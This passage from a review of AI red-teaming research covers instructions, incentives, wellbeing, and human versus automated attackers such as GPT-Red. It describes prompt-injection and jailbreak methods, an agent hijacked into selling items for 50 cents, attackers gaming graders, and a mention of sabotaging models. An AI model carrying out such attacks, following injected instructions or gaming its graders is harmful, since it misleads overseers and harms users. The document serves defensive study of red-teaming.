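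Two organisers testing the same product for the same harm could therefore set almost entirely different tasks. Organisers also give people and AI systems different instructions. People usually get a goal, sometimes with suggested strategies, and a list of things not to do. An AI attacker is more likely to get a role to play and permission to break rules, because its own safety training might otherwise stop it.

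The researchers tested how much the wording matters using instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model wrote nine versions of each text, combining three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to a person's autonomy) with three levels of detail. For example, the target might be physical harm at the vaguest level, loss of life at the next, and help with a particular poison at the most specific. This gave 45 sets of instructions.

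The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and a standard program refined them against five open models, which produced 22,500 attacks in all. After removing faulty replies, the researchers had an automated judge score the remaining 20,812.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
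| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

Medium-length instructions did worst. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the other features. The researchers suggest that short instructions let the attacker use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict the attacker without helping much.

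The averages for detail combine opposite trends. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Naming a specific danger seems to make attacks less successful when the target model has strong safeguards against it. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks based on the vague request for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for both of the more specific versions.

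Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). So an exercise may find few failures because its instructions were unhelpful, rather than because the target is safe. But the four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

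The results for examples and definitions are the weakest, because the researchers compared only five texts, some with these features and some without, rather than adding or removing the features themselves. Anthropic's and the UK institute's texts included examples, and Meta's and the UK institute's defined harm. If each text produced about the same number of usable replies, the published averages imply that attacks based on Anthropic's text succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. That gap accounts for much of both results, and the two texts also differed in other ways, such as Meta's 30-word limit on messages.

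### Whether people respond the same way

All the attackers in this experiment were AI models, so any effect on human red-teamers is an inference. The researchers say simulations can't replace research with people.

A clear definition of harm would probably help a person more than it helped the attacking model in the simulation. Naming the harm explicitly may have made the model more cautious, or made its requests easier for the target to refuse. The model also gained nothing from understanding the definition, because a separate judge decided what counted as a failure. A person often has to recognise a failure as well as cause it, as Shea-Blymyer did at DEF CON, and a definition would probably help with that.

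Examples may also affect people differently. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants kept their card of suggested attack strategies open throughout the session. Participants used one strategy, having the chatbot play a prejudiced character, in 37 of the 82 attempts. One participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the character each time. The card helped beginners get started but probably made their attacks more alike. Everyone had the card, so the study can't show what they would have tried without it. Participants said that examples about the prejudice they were testing would have helped more than the general ones on the card.

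The largest test of instructions for human red-teamers is *STAR*, in which 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model in January 2024. A program wrote a separate brief for each conversation, specifying which rule the red-teamer should try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of user to imitate. Briefs about hate speech or stereotypes also named a demographic group. Red-teamers chose their own topic within the brief.

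Google DeepMind compared samples of these conversations with samples from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and an event at DEF CON, and sorted them all into 20 themes. The people in *STAR* covered the topics their briefs assigned. Their three most common themes were bias against women and other groups, racism, and medical advice, which made up 56% of their conversations. The researchers concluded from a map of the conversations that *STAR* had good coverage with little clustering. Their counts support only part of this, since the top three themes made up 52% of Anthropic's conversations and 43% of DEF CON's. Detailed briefs let the organiser control which topics people tested, but didn't spread the conversations more evenly over the 20 themes. The exercises also used different people and models, so instructions may not explain all the differences.

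The comparison included a fourth sample, of conversations that users of a real product had flagged for bad model behaviour. About 30% of these involved advice and recommendations, compared with just over 1% of the *STAR* sample and less than 1% of each of the other two. Users may flag replies that are merely annoying, but an organiser could still use such complaints to find subjects that the instructions omit.

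The code-review experiment described earlier is better evidence that wording can change what people find. Simply asking reviewers to focus on security helped them a great deal, though they were reading code rather than attacking a model. A similar experiment for red-teaming would randomly assign people different instructions for the same target, and count distinct weaknesses as well as successful prompts.

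### Time

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews exercises that gave human red-teamers anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks. A short session may be enough for a weak target. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, red-teamers broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever red-teamers could usually break them within about a day. A limit of half an hour per person would have exaggerated the difference in robustness between the two groups of models.

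The same total hours can give different results depending on how the organiser divides them. Suppose a practised red-teamer finds a certain failure once every ten hours on average. A hundred people working for half an hour each would have a better than 99% chance of finding it between them. But if everyone first needs two hours to learn how the target behaves before they have any chance, those hundred people would find nothing, while five people working ten hours each, the same total, would still have a 98% chance.

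Kim and colleagues' study showed signs of such a learning period. Most participants began with stalled conversations and failed prompts, then improved markedly after their first success. They had only 45 minutes, so many must have run out of time just as they were becoming effective. Organisers who can't offer long sessions could invite the same people back instead of recruiting new ones each time.

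Limits on message length and number also restrict what red-teamers can find. Someone with 30 words per message can't set up a complicated scenario all at once, and someone with only a few messages can't lead up to a request gradually. Kim and colleagues' participants used up to 26 exchanges in a single attack. The few attacks that became more intense during the conversation all succeeded, by the participants' own ratings.

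### Access and feedback

Human red-teamers usually work through a chat window and know little about the system behind it. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed thought that knowing a model's hidden instructions was a bit like knowing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A red-teamer who knows the instructions can target a particular rule.

Information about the defences can also save time. A red-teamer who knows that one filter reads the request and another reads the reply can work out which of them to get past. Withholding this information makes the test more like an attack by a stranger, but a real attacker may have months to work it out. If the organiser wants to know whether the product could fail at all, it makes sense to share more.

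The drawback is that people may start to think like the defenders. A red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults suggested by the training, and became less creative. A team could keep some members uninformed at first and brief them later. The exercises described here did not randomly vary how much information red-teamers received, so the size of the benefit or the drawback is unknown.

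Automated attackers often get a score after every attempt and use it to plan the next one. People more often find out whether an attack worked only after they submit a report, if at all. Faster feedback should help them improve, but it also teaches them what the judge scores highly, which may differ from what would do harm. Slow feedback and attacks tailored to the judge were both problems in a large bug bounty at Anthropic.

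### Anthropic's bounty on its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty for jailbreaking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. Anthropic had fitted it with two classifiers, one to check what users wrote and one to check the model's replies as it produced them. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

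Anthropic recruited mostly through an announcement on its website, received about 800 applications and invited 405 people. Claude 3 Opus scored the written answers on applicants' effort, skill and ethics. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bugs full-time. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers estimated that people worked for 4,720 hours in total (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400), or roughly 26 hours per active person.

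A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions the model had answered. A program compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and counted it if its score for detail was at least half of theirs. For most of the bounty, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. They also had a description of how the defences fitted together.

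Nobody won the full prize. Of 113 reports, 85 were eligible. Nine of those got more than six answers past the halfway mark, but none got all ten past it. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five passing answers, and no individual had more than six across all their reports. The hardest question appeared in only four successful reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different set of questions could have made the same defences look much better or worse.

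Most of the reports that scored best exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a dangerous question as an innocent one and got an answer containing many of the technical terms the grading program checked for. Others got the model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include enough of those terms. Researchers who read such answers judged many of them much less useful to an attacker than one would expect from their scores. Anthropic was paying for answers that passed the grading, and feedback on which ones had passed may have helped participants produce them.

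The reward rule may also have hidden stronger attacks. The researchers point out that an answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail, so participants had little reason to push for more. The classifiers were also unusually strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so the result is little evidence of how a version that people would want to use would perform.

One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. It turned out that the system could send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged the reply. The researchers did not count this as a defeat for the classifiers, but it was a serious failure of the product that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

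Anthropic paid about $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for completing surveys about working hours. This averages about $20 per estimated hour of attack, though most of the money went to people with successful answers.

### What different rewards encourage

Pay in other exercises varies widely. Kim and colleagues' participants got $38 for a session of two hours or more, while a study of security professionals offered $2,000 for ten hours. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's relaunched contest. Gray Swan released new prompt-injection scenarios every week until November 2, so participants could not spend the whole contest perfecting an attack on one scenario.

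According to Kahn, attacking agents now takes so much technical skill that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Fredrikson said the contest's online community of about 15,000 people would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it going. The best performers may also be invited to work on tests for companies, which gives participants a reason to do well even if they don't win a prize.

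The size of a prize fund affects how many people take part, and the rule for dividing it affects how they spend their time. Suppose a red-teamer can spend a day rewording a known attack to produce 40 successful prompts, looking for minor weaknesses and expecting to find two, or looking for a critical weakness with a 10% chance of success. Assume each new weakness comes with one successful prompt. The table shows the average earnings for each option under three rules.

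| How they spend the day | $10 per successful prompt | $200 per new weakness | $50 per new minor weakness, $10,000 per new critical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a known attack | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| Looking for minor weaknesses | $20 | $400 | $100 |
| Looking for a critical weakness | $1 | $20 | $1,000 |

Paying by volume suits an organiser who wants many examples for training a filter, but it gives people little reason to try anything new. That may be why some of Anthropic's crowd workers reused templates in 2022.

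Paying only for the first report of a weakness removes the reward for copying and encourages people to report quickly. It may also encourage them to submit before they have worked out how serious the weakness is, or to hide promising ideas from colleagues.

Paying by severity makes the search for critical weaknesses worthwhile on average. But a red-teamer with a 10% chance of finding one each day has a 35% chance of finding none in ten days, and may not be able to afford to continue. A basic fee with a bonus for severe findings would shift some of that risk to the organiser. The organiser also has to define severity carefully, since red-teamers will aim for whatever earns the bonus.

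Some contests reward short attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* describes one that scored submissions partly by how many turns of conversation they took, with no points above a certain number. This favours attacks that are easy to repeat, which are often more dangerous. It also discourages people from testing long conversations, so a high share of quick successes may partly reflect the scoring.

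*STAR* paid people by the hour, at a local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. It warns that rewarding people for finding harms that are easy to identify can lead them to all look for the same ones. Hourly pay avoids this, but it gives people less reason to keep trying when an attack is difficult. These exercises differ in too many ways to show which form of pay works best. An organiser could find out by paying similar groups in different ways to attack the same target.

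### Deadlines, scope and the fate of reports

A red-teamer inside a company may have the skill to find a serious failure but not the freedom to look for it. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners at 17 organisations in China, including technology companies, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. The researchers used two of the interviews mainly to refine their questions.

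Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a fault in the basic design is expensive to fix and may delay the launch. One red-teamer said the boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

Another team worked on weather software. They got into the system behind it and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The company's leaders at first liked the fake disaster stories the team had produced, and considered using them to promote the product. Later, they angrily ordered the team to stop the attacks. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which was part of the system's design.

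The scope of a test can be just as restrictive. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive words and had to write prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people each monitored their own list of keywords and discussed little else. Such a test may satisfy a regulator, but a model can give dangerous advice without using any word on the list. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

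Red-teamers also had little authority. In one project, six junior people attacked a system that 17 senior engineers were defending. Another team had only four part-time interns. People in these positions may find it hard to insist that the company fix a fault, especially if the engineers who must fix it also decide whether it is real. The university researchers seemed to have more freedom, and two of them said they had reported their findings directly to regulators.

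These are the interviewees' own accounts, and the study did not measure how many failures their organisations missed. Companies elsewhere may work differently. Still, extra skill would not solve some of these problems. Before testing starts, an organisation can agree who may stop an attack, who will decide how to respond to each report, and whether a serious finding can delay the release. It can also start testing earlier, when changes are easier to make. If it leaves a reported fault unrepaired, the record will still show that the red-teamer found it.

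### Distress and how to reduce it

Red-teaming can mean reading violent, sexual or hateful material for hours. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that it differs from content moderation because red-teamers help create the material. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to talk to it like a racist. Red-teamers in earlier interviews described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

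An experiment in virtual reality suggests that knowing this gives only partial protection. Participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a virtual learner when she answered questions wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only by text.

Less is known about how common lasting harm is. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. Moderators may see thousands of images a day, which most red-teamers don't. The crowd workers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise felt positive about the task overall.

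Kim and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. Their participants' distress rose by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Negative feelings increased more in people who found the task more frustrating. Those who were happier with their university became less distressed, so the same material may affect two red-teamers very differently.

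Besides screening applicants, the researchers watched participants for distress during the session. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and one asked to finish ten minutes early. Afterwards, they did a breathing exercise and talked with the researchers. Nobody later reported lasting distress. But everyone had the same protections, and the final questionnaire came before the breathing exercise, so the study can't show whether any of the protections helped.

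These studies did not test other proposals either. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists content warnings, breaks, checks on people's mood and a choice of topics. *STAR* included rest breaks and let people opt out. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team uses research on wellbeing when deciding how to work. Pendse and colleagues look to other jobs with similar strains, such as acting, therapy and war photography.

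Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and one person said staff had to look after their own mental health. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Confidentiality can make matters worse, since red-teamers may not be free to talk about what they have seen.

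Automation won't end people's exposure to disturbing material while they still have to read the results. When researchers reviewed a sample of their 22,500 simulated attacks, they found stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

An organiser could test a protection with a simple experiment, for instance by giving a random half of the team shorter sessions and comparing both groups' distress and findings over several weeks. Both measures matter because shorter sessions might leave people less upset but also stop them before they had learned how the target behaves. Letting people avoid certain topics could also weaken the testing, as the harms that most people would rather not read about could be missed. The organiser would need to record who had opted out of what and find someone willing to cover the gaps.

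## People compared with automated attackers, and working with them

Automated attackers can try thousands of prompts while a person writes a few, without the distress that reading the material can cause people. But expert human attackers used to get past defences that stopped these programs. By late 2026, the advantage has shifted towards automated attackers for one part of the job, writing attacks to achieve a goal that somebody else has set. Researchers have hardly compared people and machines on the other parts.

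### People ahead in October 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, which often used fixed lists of known attacks. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

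They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for an AI agent, watched its reasoning and actions, and learned whether each attack had worked. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The researchers compared the participants with a search program in which one language model rewrote earlier attacks and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The program kept the most promising attacks for further rewriting. When a defence scored text for suspicion, the program received the score.

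The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

This way of counting favours people. Hundreds of participants could attempt a scenario, and people were credited if any one of them succeeded, but the program had only one run. If runs were independent, a program with a 69% chance of success would succeed at least once in three runs 97% of the time. In practice, a program that fails a scenario once will often fail it again. Nasr and colleagues expected more runs to help the program considerably.

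Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. So in October 2025 a crowd clearly beat one run of this program, but a single person had to be very good to match it. That comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest also paid extra for short attacks, so people had a reason to spend time shortening attacks that already worked.

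The program's attacks were not especially original. The researchers looked through them briefly and noticed no strategy that was completely new.

### GPT-Red in July 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker trained by rewarding successful attacks, and reported that the attacker could develop realistic prompt injections from start to finish. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger system of the same kind. GPT-Red trained against a group of other models that were learning to resist it, so each side had to keep improving. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 models.

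OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of the automated attacker GPT-Red, compares the system with people on scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest. The researchers removed the human-written attacks and had AI models write new ones, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The success rate was 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target.

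The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which anybody succeeded, although the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report that at least one person broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and that was the lowest share for any model in the contest. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of its scenarios. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate, which fits the lower figure better. Nasr's team counted any one person's success as a success for the whole group, while OpenAI used something closer to the success rate of a typical attack. This difference in counting explains some of the apparent reversal between the two studies.

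Access to the target differed too. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, and could try out attacks before submitting them. GPT-Red could also test attacks on the target, but it typically saw only the user's latest message and the text it was allowed to replace. During training it often received the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of its reply, and sometimes comments from automated judges. Those probabilities can give an attacker some idea of how close the model came to complying, which a person can't tell from a refusal.

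The number of tries matters as well. An attacker with a 13% chance on each of ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others, but the figure shows how much an attacker can gain from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 also improved greatly once it could test its attacks. Extra tries don't explain everything, though, because GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both used the same number of tests.

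People also had less opportunity to attack GPT-5.1, which joined the contest only for the second of the two main rounds and drew the fewest attempts of any model. The contestants included beginners, while GPT-Red had practised on an enormous scale. A fairer contest would give a few of the best red-teamers the same number of tests, the same feedback and several weeks to prepare. They would probably do much better than 13%, but they would have a large gap to close.

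GPT-Red's skill extended beyond its training exercises. The contest scenarios were new to it, and it also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item costing more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI's staff chose all three goals, described the system to GPT-Red and supplied the simulation.

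Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything. People may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, which the experiment could not test because its scenarios were fixed in advance. GPT-Red has also had less training on image-based attacks, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its lead in prompt injection may not extend to them.

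OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the target's reasoning. Contestants in 2025 had used the same idea in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red may well have found the attack independently, but the example is weak evidence that automated systems now find attacks that people don't.

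The researchers tried the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, which had been trained against GPT-Red. None worked, and the one recorded success turned out to be a grading error. GPT-Red still succeeded in a little under 4% of attempts in similar scenarios. The result shows that a collection of human attacks soon loses its value as a test. People may still be able to break GPT-5.6, since these attacks dated from 2025 and nobody had adapted them to the new model.

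### Seven experts in September 2026

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so most other teams have to compare human red-teamers with weaker automated attackers. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of attacker to test a defence against prompt injection. The defence turns text from outside sources into a picture before the model reads it. Models can read these pictures well, but they are less likely to follow instructions in them.

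The researchers hired seven experienced red-teamers through a specialist company. The red-teamers spent 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, trying to hijack a banking assistant built on each of four models. They could see the assistant's replies and every action it took. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) worked against at least one model, with or without the defence. They averaged one success every 22 minutes of work, at about $52 each, though many of the 386 may exploit the same weakness.

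One of the two automated attackers learned short endings to add to a fixed attack. The other was a language model that wrote complete attacks and revised them after seeing the results. The researchers then pooled all the successful attacks and replayed them against every model. The table gives the number of cases, out of 42, in which at least one attack worked. Each case pairs a user's task with a harmful goal.

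| Model | Form of the outside text | Experts' attacks alone | Experts' and automated attacks | Added by automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Text | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Picture | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Text | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Picture | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Picture | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 6 | 6 | 0 |
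| Claude Opus 4.7 | Picture | 5 | 5 | 0 |

These counts come from published percentages. Zhang and colleagues report a total of 45 cases for the pooled results, but the percentages for these four models give whole numbers only if the total is 42.

On GPT-5.4 mini with ordinary text, the automated attacks broke 15 cases that none of the experts' attacks did, more than 40% of all the cases that anyone broke. On the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the automated attacks broke no cases that the experts had missed. However, the experts had attacked these two models directly, while the automated attackers had never practised on them, so the researchers could only replay automated attacks designed for other models. The result shows that skilled people can still break strong models, but not that a program with the same access would have failed.

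The table also doesn't show how many cases only the experts broke, and the automated attacks may have broken many of the same ones. The experts and the automated attacks had different budgets, too. The program that wrote complete attacks produced 450 for each model it targeted, half for text and half for pictures, and practised on only 25 cases because of cost limits. If the experts divided their work evenly, they submitted about 720 strategies per model. Someone with $20,000 to spend might have found more by hiring fewer experts and running the program for longer, but the study doesn't test this.

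### Tools for human attackers

People can also use software to attack faster. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors looking for text that a classifier would misjudge. The contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find an example by hand and 13 minutes with a tool that helped them rewrite text.

The researchers then trained the classifier on the successful attacks, and the contractors now needed 44 minutes by hand. Their time with the tool roughly doubled, which implies about 26 minutes. The tool therefore seems to have saved at least a third of the time against both the original and the retrained classifier, though the 44-minute estimate is imprecise (95% interval 31 to 67). These models are long out of date, but the study design is still useful because the same kind of worker did the same job with and without the tool. The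 researchers had already decided what counted as a failure, so the tool helped people produce failures faster but didn't help them choose what to look for.

Later evidence from larger groups is harder to interpret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 1,674 people who attacked language models in 30 online puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. People who wrote scripts to send some or all of their attacks solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked entirely by hand.

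Participants chose their own method, and those who can write a script may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also had to guess the method from the records. They began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. If someone tried five prompts and lost interest, that session would count as a failed manual attack, which would make scripts look better even if they didn't help.

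In the same records, people who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of puzzles, and those who used only scripts solved 76.9%. Mixing may be less effective, or people may turn to scripts after failing by hand, which would give the mixed group more than its share of hard puzzles. When manual attackers succeeded, they were sometimes much faster, particularly on puzzles that needed an unusual idea rather than a systematic search.

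Newer tools take less skill to operate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a system that builds and runs attacks after the user describes a goal in ordinary language. In its developers' test, it ran 674 attacks for 68 goals in about three hours, with a success rate of around 85% against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. The system classed 232 of the results as critical. If a person spent five minutes checking each of those, the checking would take more than 19 hours. The developers did not ask human red-teamers to pursue the same goals, so the test doesn't show what an expert would have added or missed.

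Other researchers have tried to give automated attackers some of the variety of a human team. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests from the point of view of an invented person, then used the rewritten requests to attack another copy of GPT-4o. Without a persona, 11% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate rose to 28% with a historical revisionist and 18% with a political strategist, but only to 13% with a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor.

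The two expert personas made the wording of the attacks more alike. When the program invented a series of ordinary users instead, the attacks became more varied than the originals, and 15% of them succeeded. However, the experiment measured variety by repeated words, not distinct techniques. GPT-4o judged the results, so the experiment may have missed harms that GPT-4o is bad at recognising.

More importantly, nobody in the experiment belonged to the groups the program imitated. A model imitating a yoga instructor may miss what a real one would notice. Personas might still help human red-teamers by suggesting users they had not thought of, but Deng and colleagues did not test this. In the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment by Yu and colleagues, help from ChatGPT made no clear difference to people's best attacks. Researchers could test persona tools by giving them to a random half of a team and counting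 the distinct failures each half finds.

### What each side should do

All the direct comparisons above concern attacks with a stated goal. Machines are now very good at these attacks, and GPT-Red is probably better than most people at prompt injection. An organiser who has a strong automated attacker should use it for the long work of varying and repeating attacks, and save skilled people for the targets or kinds of attack it handles badly.

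None of these studies compares people with machines at choosing the goal. At DEF CON, Shea-Blymyer had to choose what to test and decided on legal advice, while GPT-Red was given an objective for each exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that organisers usually leave people to turn background information into a plan of attack, but give AI agents detailed methods. Chouldechova and colleagues describe manual work as critical for discovering new kinds of attack. These papers show how organisers divide the work and what researchers believe, but an AI system might also suggest good goals if asked.

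Noticing a failure that nobody was looking for is a separate skill. Itkonen and colleagues' software testers did this when they found failures outside the part of the program they were meant to be testing. An automated attacker rewarded only for its assigned goal gets no reward for reporting anything else, even if its records contain something worse. The closest thing to a comparison is the exercise by Treutlein and colleagues, in which a researcher caught two sabotaging models that an AI auditor had not reported. But the researcher built on the auditor's work, and one person's results are very little evidence.

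Many studies compare people and machines at judging harm, including the earlier tests of automated judges against human labels. They treat the human label as correct, so they can show how often a program disagrees with people but not when the program is right. Automated attackers add another problem because they learn to exploit the judge. One of Nasr's attackers earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. When a target was told not to use Unicode symbols, an attacker trained by OpenAI asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Human attackers exploit graders too, as they did in Anthropic's bounty, so someone other than the attacker should check the results.

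The company with an email assistant could sensibly divide the work by having someone who knows the customers decide which outcomes would hurt them most. The automated attacker would then try to cause those outcomes overnight. In the morning, people would check the attacks marked as successful, group those that share a weakness, and read a random sample of the rest for failures the program wasn't told to look for. They would also spend some time using the assistant before reading the program's results, which could draw them towards the same attacks.

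Researchers could test the untried parts of this arrangement by giving expert red-teamers and an AI system the same new product and the same budget, but no list of harms. Other experts would check the reported failures and rank their severity without knowing which side had written each report. A third group, of people working with the AI system, would show whether the combination finds serious failures that neither side finds alone.

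## Whether red-teaming can be taught

An organisation that wants better red-teamers can hire skilled people or train the people it has. Experienced people are scarce. Most of the practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed were in their first year of red-teaming, and none had more than four years of experience.

To show that a red-teaming course works, researchers would have to find that its graduates discover more failures, or more serious ones, than comparable people who had not taken it. They would have to test both groups on a target that neither had practised on, since people may otherwise have learned one product's weaknesses instead of how to look for weaknesses. Researchers would also have to assign people to the course at random, because those who choose to take one may already be more motivated or skilled.

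No published study appears to have tested AI red-teamers in this way, or even to have measured the same red-teamers before and after training. The available evidence comes from studies of related tasks, and each lacks some of what would be needed to show that red-teaming can be taught.

### The closest randomised trial

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tried to get crowd workers to write reading-comprehension questions that people could answer but AI models would get wrong. It randomly assigned the workers to four groups. The baseline group had only written instructions, with examples of good and bad questions. A second group also had to explain each question. The last two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds, with feedback after each. Experts graded the work in one group, while fellow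 workers did most of the grading in the other.

The researchers measured how far two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, scored below people on a sample of about 470 questions from each group. They then repeated the measurement using only the sampled questions whose checkers all agreed on the answer.

| Group | RoBERTa, whole sample | RoBERTa, agreed questions | UnifiedQA, whole sample | UnifiedQA, agreed questions |
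|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 8.7 points | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Written explanations | 8.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Tutorial and peer feedback | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Tutorial and expert feedback | 12.2 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

On the agreed questions, expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Peer feedback helped against RoBERTa but not against UnifiedQA, the stronger model. Nangia and colleagues prefer the agreed questions because an ambiguous question can defeat a model without exposing a weakness. That is reasonable, but using only those questions removes 42% of the expert-feedback group's sample and only 29% of the baseline group's. On the whole sample, expert feedback made no difference against UnifiedQA.

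The experts also decided who could continue. Only 20% of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round. If skill follows a bell curve, the best 20% of any group are on average 1.4 standard deviations above its mean. Even if the grades correlated at only 0.5 with true skill, keeping the top 20% by grade would raise average skill by 0.7 standard deviations without anyone learning anything. The trial shows that training and selection together can produce harder questions, but not how much each contributed. A fairer test of the training would have kept everyone in the final round.

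The peer-feedback group also took the tutorial, practised and went through several cuts, but those steps alone were evidently not enough to beat UnifiedQA. The experts may have given better advice or simply chosen better workers. They agreed with one another more than the peers did (0.65 compared with 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their grades were a better basis for both advice and selection. But expert grading is slow, taking about half an hour per worker in each round.

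Red-teaming also involves more than writing hard questions. The workers never saw a model's answers, so they could not adapt to them. Both models are long out of date.

*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) reports a similar benefit from expert help. Models scored five points lower on examples that crowd workers wrote with linguists' help than on examples that other workers wrote without it. But the linguists helped while the workers were writing, so the result doesn't show what the workers could have done after the linguists left.

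### What hacking exercises leave out

Many people learn to find security weaknesses from online exercises that resemble capture-the-flag contests. For *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek completed 313 challenges from 31 popular exercises and checked each exercise for 30 features that researchers who study learning recommend. The organisers of 15 of the exercises commented on the results.

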